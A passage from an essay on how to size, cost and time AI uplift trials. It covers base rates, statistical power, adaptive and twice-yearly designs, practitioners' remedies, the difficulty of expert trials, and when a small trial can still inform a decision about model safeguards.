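A pilot has to be large to estimate the base rate precisely. If the true rate is 6.6%, a pilot with ten controls has a 50% chance of recording no successes. If 3 of 50 controls succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 2% to 16%, and the number needed to detect a doubling could be from about 110 to 1,100 per group. A pilot like this can expose a badly wrong assumption, such as Active Site's 18.8%, but it can't determine the final sample size precisely. It needs no AI group, though, and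 several later trials could use its result if they kept the same tasks.

In an adaptive trial, researchers change the number of participants as results come in. In the simplest version, they look only at the overall success rate. Active Site planned for about 30% of all participants to complete the core sequence, and about 6% did. Researchers could have seen this without knowing who had AI, and then recruited more people without biasing the comparison. But the trial randomised everyone in one batch, so the low rate became clear only near the end.

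Researchers can also compare the groups halfway through and stop early if the answer is clear. Testing twice at the 0.05 threshold would produce false positives 8.3% of the time, so they would need a threshold of about 0.03 for each test. To detect the doubling from 6.6%, such a trial would need up to about 350 people per group. If the doubling were real, the trial would stop halfway about 46% of the time, so it would need an average of 270 people per group. Trials that stop early tend to be those in which chance has exaggerated the effect. If each half takes eight weeks, a trial that doesn't stop early takes sixteen, and the models may change during that time.

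METR mentions a "continuous" trial, which would keep recruiting people and give them new models as developers release them. During the Active Site trial, developers released a new model about every two weeks. At that pace, giving each one to 73 people for eight weeks would put about 290 people with AI in the laboratory at any time, plus the controls. A continuous trial would therefore have to skip most releases. It would also need to recruit controls throughout, since people recruited a year earlier might have had different skills or a different search engine.

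### Cost, time and the twice-yearly proposal

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Extra participants would cost less than that, because most of the costs were fixed. If two-thirds were fixed, each extra participant would cost about $4,100, and adding a model with 73 users would cost about $300,000. On the same assumption, a trial with 318 people per group would cost roughly $3.9 million, and one with 903 per group roughly $8.7 million.

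These figures are probably too low for the largest trials, because the "fixed" costs cover a laboratory and staff for only about 150 participants. A trial with 636 participants would need about four such laboratories, or about four eight-week rounds in one laboratory.

Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial and wrote METR's essay about it, thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such trials well. He suggests that AI companies could pool their contributions, or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. A dedicated team could also work faster the second time, although it would face new problems, such as teaching novices to use new models and searching hundreds of pages of transcripts for wrong advice.

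Righetti says his proposal for twice-yearly trials breaks down if a developer can't reverse a release, if the stakes between trials are intolerably high, or if the next trial is too far away.

With a base rate of 6.6%, a trial the size of Active Site's would have about 89% power to detect a rise to 25% and 70% power to detect a rise to 20%, but only about 28% power to detect a doubling to 13.2%. Pooling four such trials over two years would give about 300 people per group, nearly enough to detect a doubling. But the pooled result would measure the average effect of models from those two years, and the newest might be much more helpful than the oldest.

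Twice-yearly trials would therefore be a reasonable way to detect a large jump in uplift, but they would include too few models to show whether benchmarks rank models correctly. Researchers could use each trial to estimate the current level of uplift, then use benchmarks to judge whether a new model is so much more capable that the estimate no longer applies.

### What practitioners recommend

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and grouped the remedies the practitioners proposed under nine headings. Several of the nine would change how large a sample needs to be, but none is simply to use a larger sample.

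Two of them would help researchers pool information across trials. A standard library of tasks would give researchers the base rate before they started and let them combine results from several trials. One expert saw "huge economies of scale" in this. Agreed conventions for control groups would also help, because trials that allow their controls different tools are hard to combine. Tiered access to sensitive results, a ninth heading, could let researchers combine trials whose details developers can't publish.

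Other remedies keep the effect from being diluted. Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 20%, but one in five controls secretly uses it. The control rate rises to 8%, and the trial needs 128 people per group instead of 73. The practitioners suggested separating the groups physically, blocking websites, and offering an amnesty after the trial so that people can admit to cheating. They also recommended that developers keep fixed versions of models available to researchers. Because people differ in their ability to use AI, researchers could measure that ability during recruitment, balance the groups on it, or train everyone beforehand.

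The expert from an AI company suggested using AI agents as extra participants in pilots. Agents could quickly and cheaply find tasks with broken instructions, but their success rate is weak evidence of how often a novice would succeed, which is the number planners most need.

Another expert recommended natural experiments, in which a company releases a product to some users before others and researchers compare the two groups. This could provide thousands of participants at little cost for studies of productivity. It is much less useful for studying misuse, because nobody can observe how many attackers succeed.

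The last remedy is more analysis of the detailed logs that uplift trials produce, as in the transcript study of the Active Site trial.

### Why expert trials are harder to enlarge

Many of the questions that now concern developers are about experts, such as whether AI could help a skilled team design something new. Recruiting enough experts is difficult. For Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 took part. Those participants needed little or no relevant coursework. The pool of people with a doctorate in the right speciality is far smaller.

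Experts are also expensive. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about using law students in a study because practising lawyers cost too much. METR first paid its programmers $150 an hour. At that rate, Active Site's 156 hours would cost $23,400 per person, and a trial with two groups of 318 experts would cost almost $15 million in pay alone.

Grading also limits the size of a trial, because the people qualified to grade experts' work are often the people researchers want to recruit as participants. Even for Amazon's novices, four to six experts rated each of about 700 plans, a total of at least 2,800 ratings. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a significant constraint on scale and suggest that AI systems could give preliminary scores for experts to check. That might save time, but an AI grader that favours the style of AI-written plans would bias the comparison.

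METR adds that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and that work on dangerous subjects needs more oversight. It recommends starting pilots of expert trials now. Expert trials do have one statistical advantage, because experts succeed at known tasks more often than novices do. If half the control group can do the work, detecting a change takes fewer people than it does among novices.

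### When a smaller trial is worth running

A trial with less than 80% power can still be worthwhile if its result might change a decision. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it doubles a novice's odds of success. Suppose also that adding extra safeguards to a model causes a loss of 1 unit, and releasing a dangerous model without them causes an average loss of 10 units. The safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%.

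A developer who puts the chance at 5% would release the model without the safeguards, with an expected loss of 0.50 units. If it ran a trial first and added the safeguards only after a significant result, the expected loss would fall to 0.39 with 36% power and to 0.19 with 80% power. The Active Site paper gives 36% as the power of its own trial, which had 153 people. Reaching 80% would take about 630 in total. The larger trial reduces the loss more, but the first 153 people reduce it by about 1.7 times as much per person as the rest.

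The small trial would not change the decision of a developer who puts the chance of danger at 50%. This developer would use safeguards without a trial, and would keep using them unless its estimate fell below 10%. A non-significant result would lower the estimate only to 40% if the trial had 36% power, and to 17% if it had 80% power. The trial would need about 90% power, or roughly 870 people, before a non-significant result could justify removing the safeguards.

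Small trials are therefore more useful for raising a concern than for dismissing one. This matters for precautionary decisions such as OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-6 Astra in biology, which further laboratory studies might change. If a doubling is the threshold for concern, a null result from another trial of 150 novices should not be enough to change the rating.

A late answer may also be less useful than a rough one that arrives in time. If a trial with 870 participants takes six rounds of eight weeks, it will finish after the developer has replaced the model. A warning is also useful only if the developer can act on it. Righetti notes that recent safeguards against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build, and he advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed.
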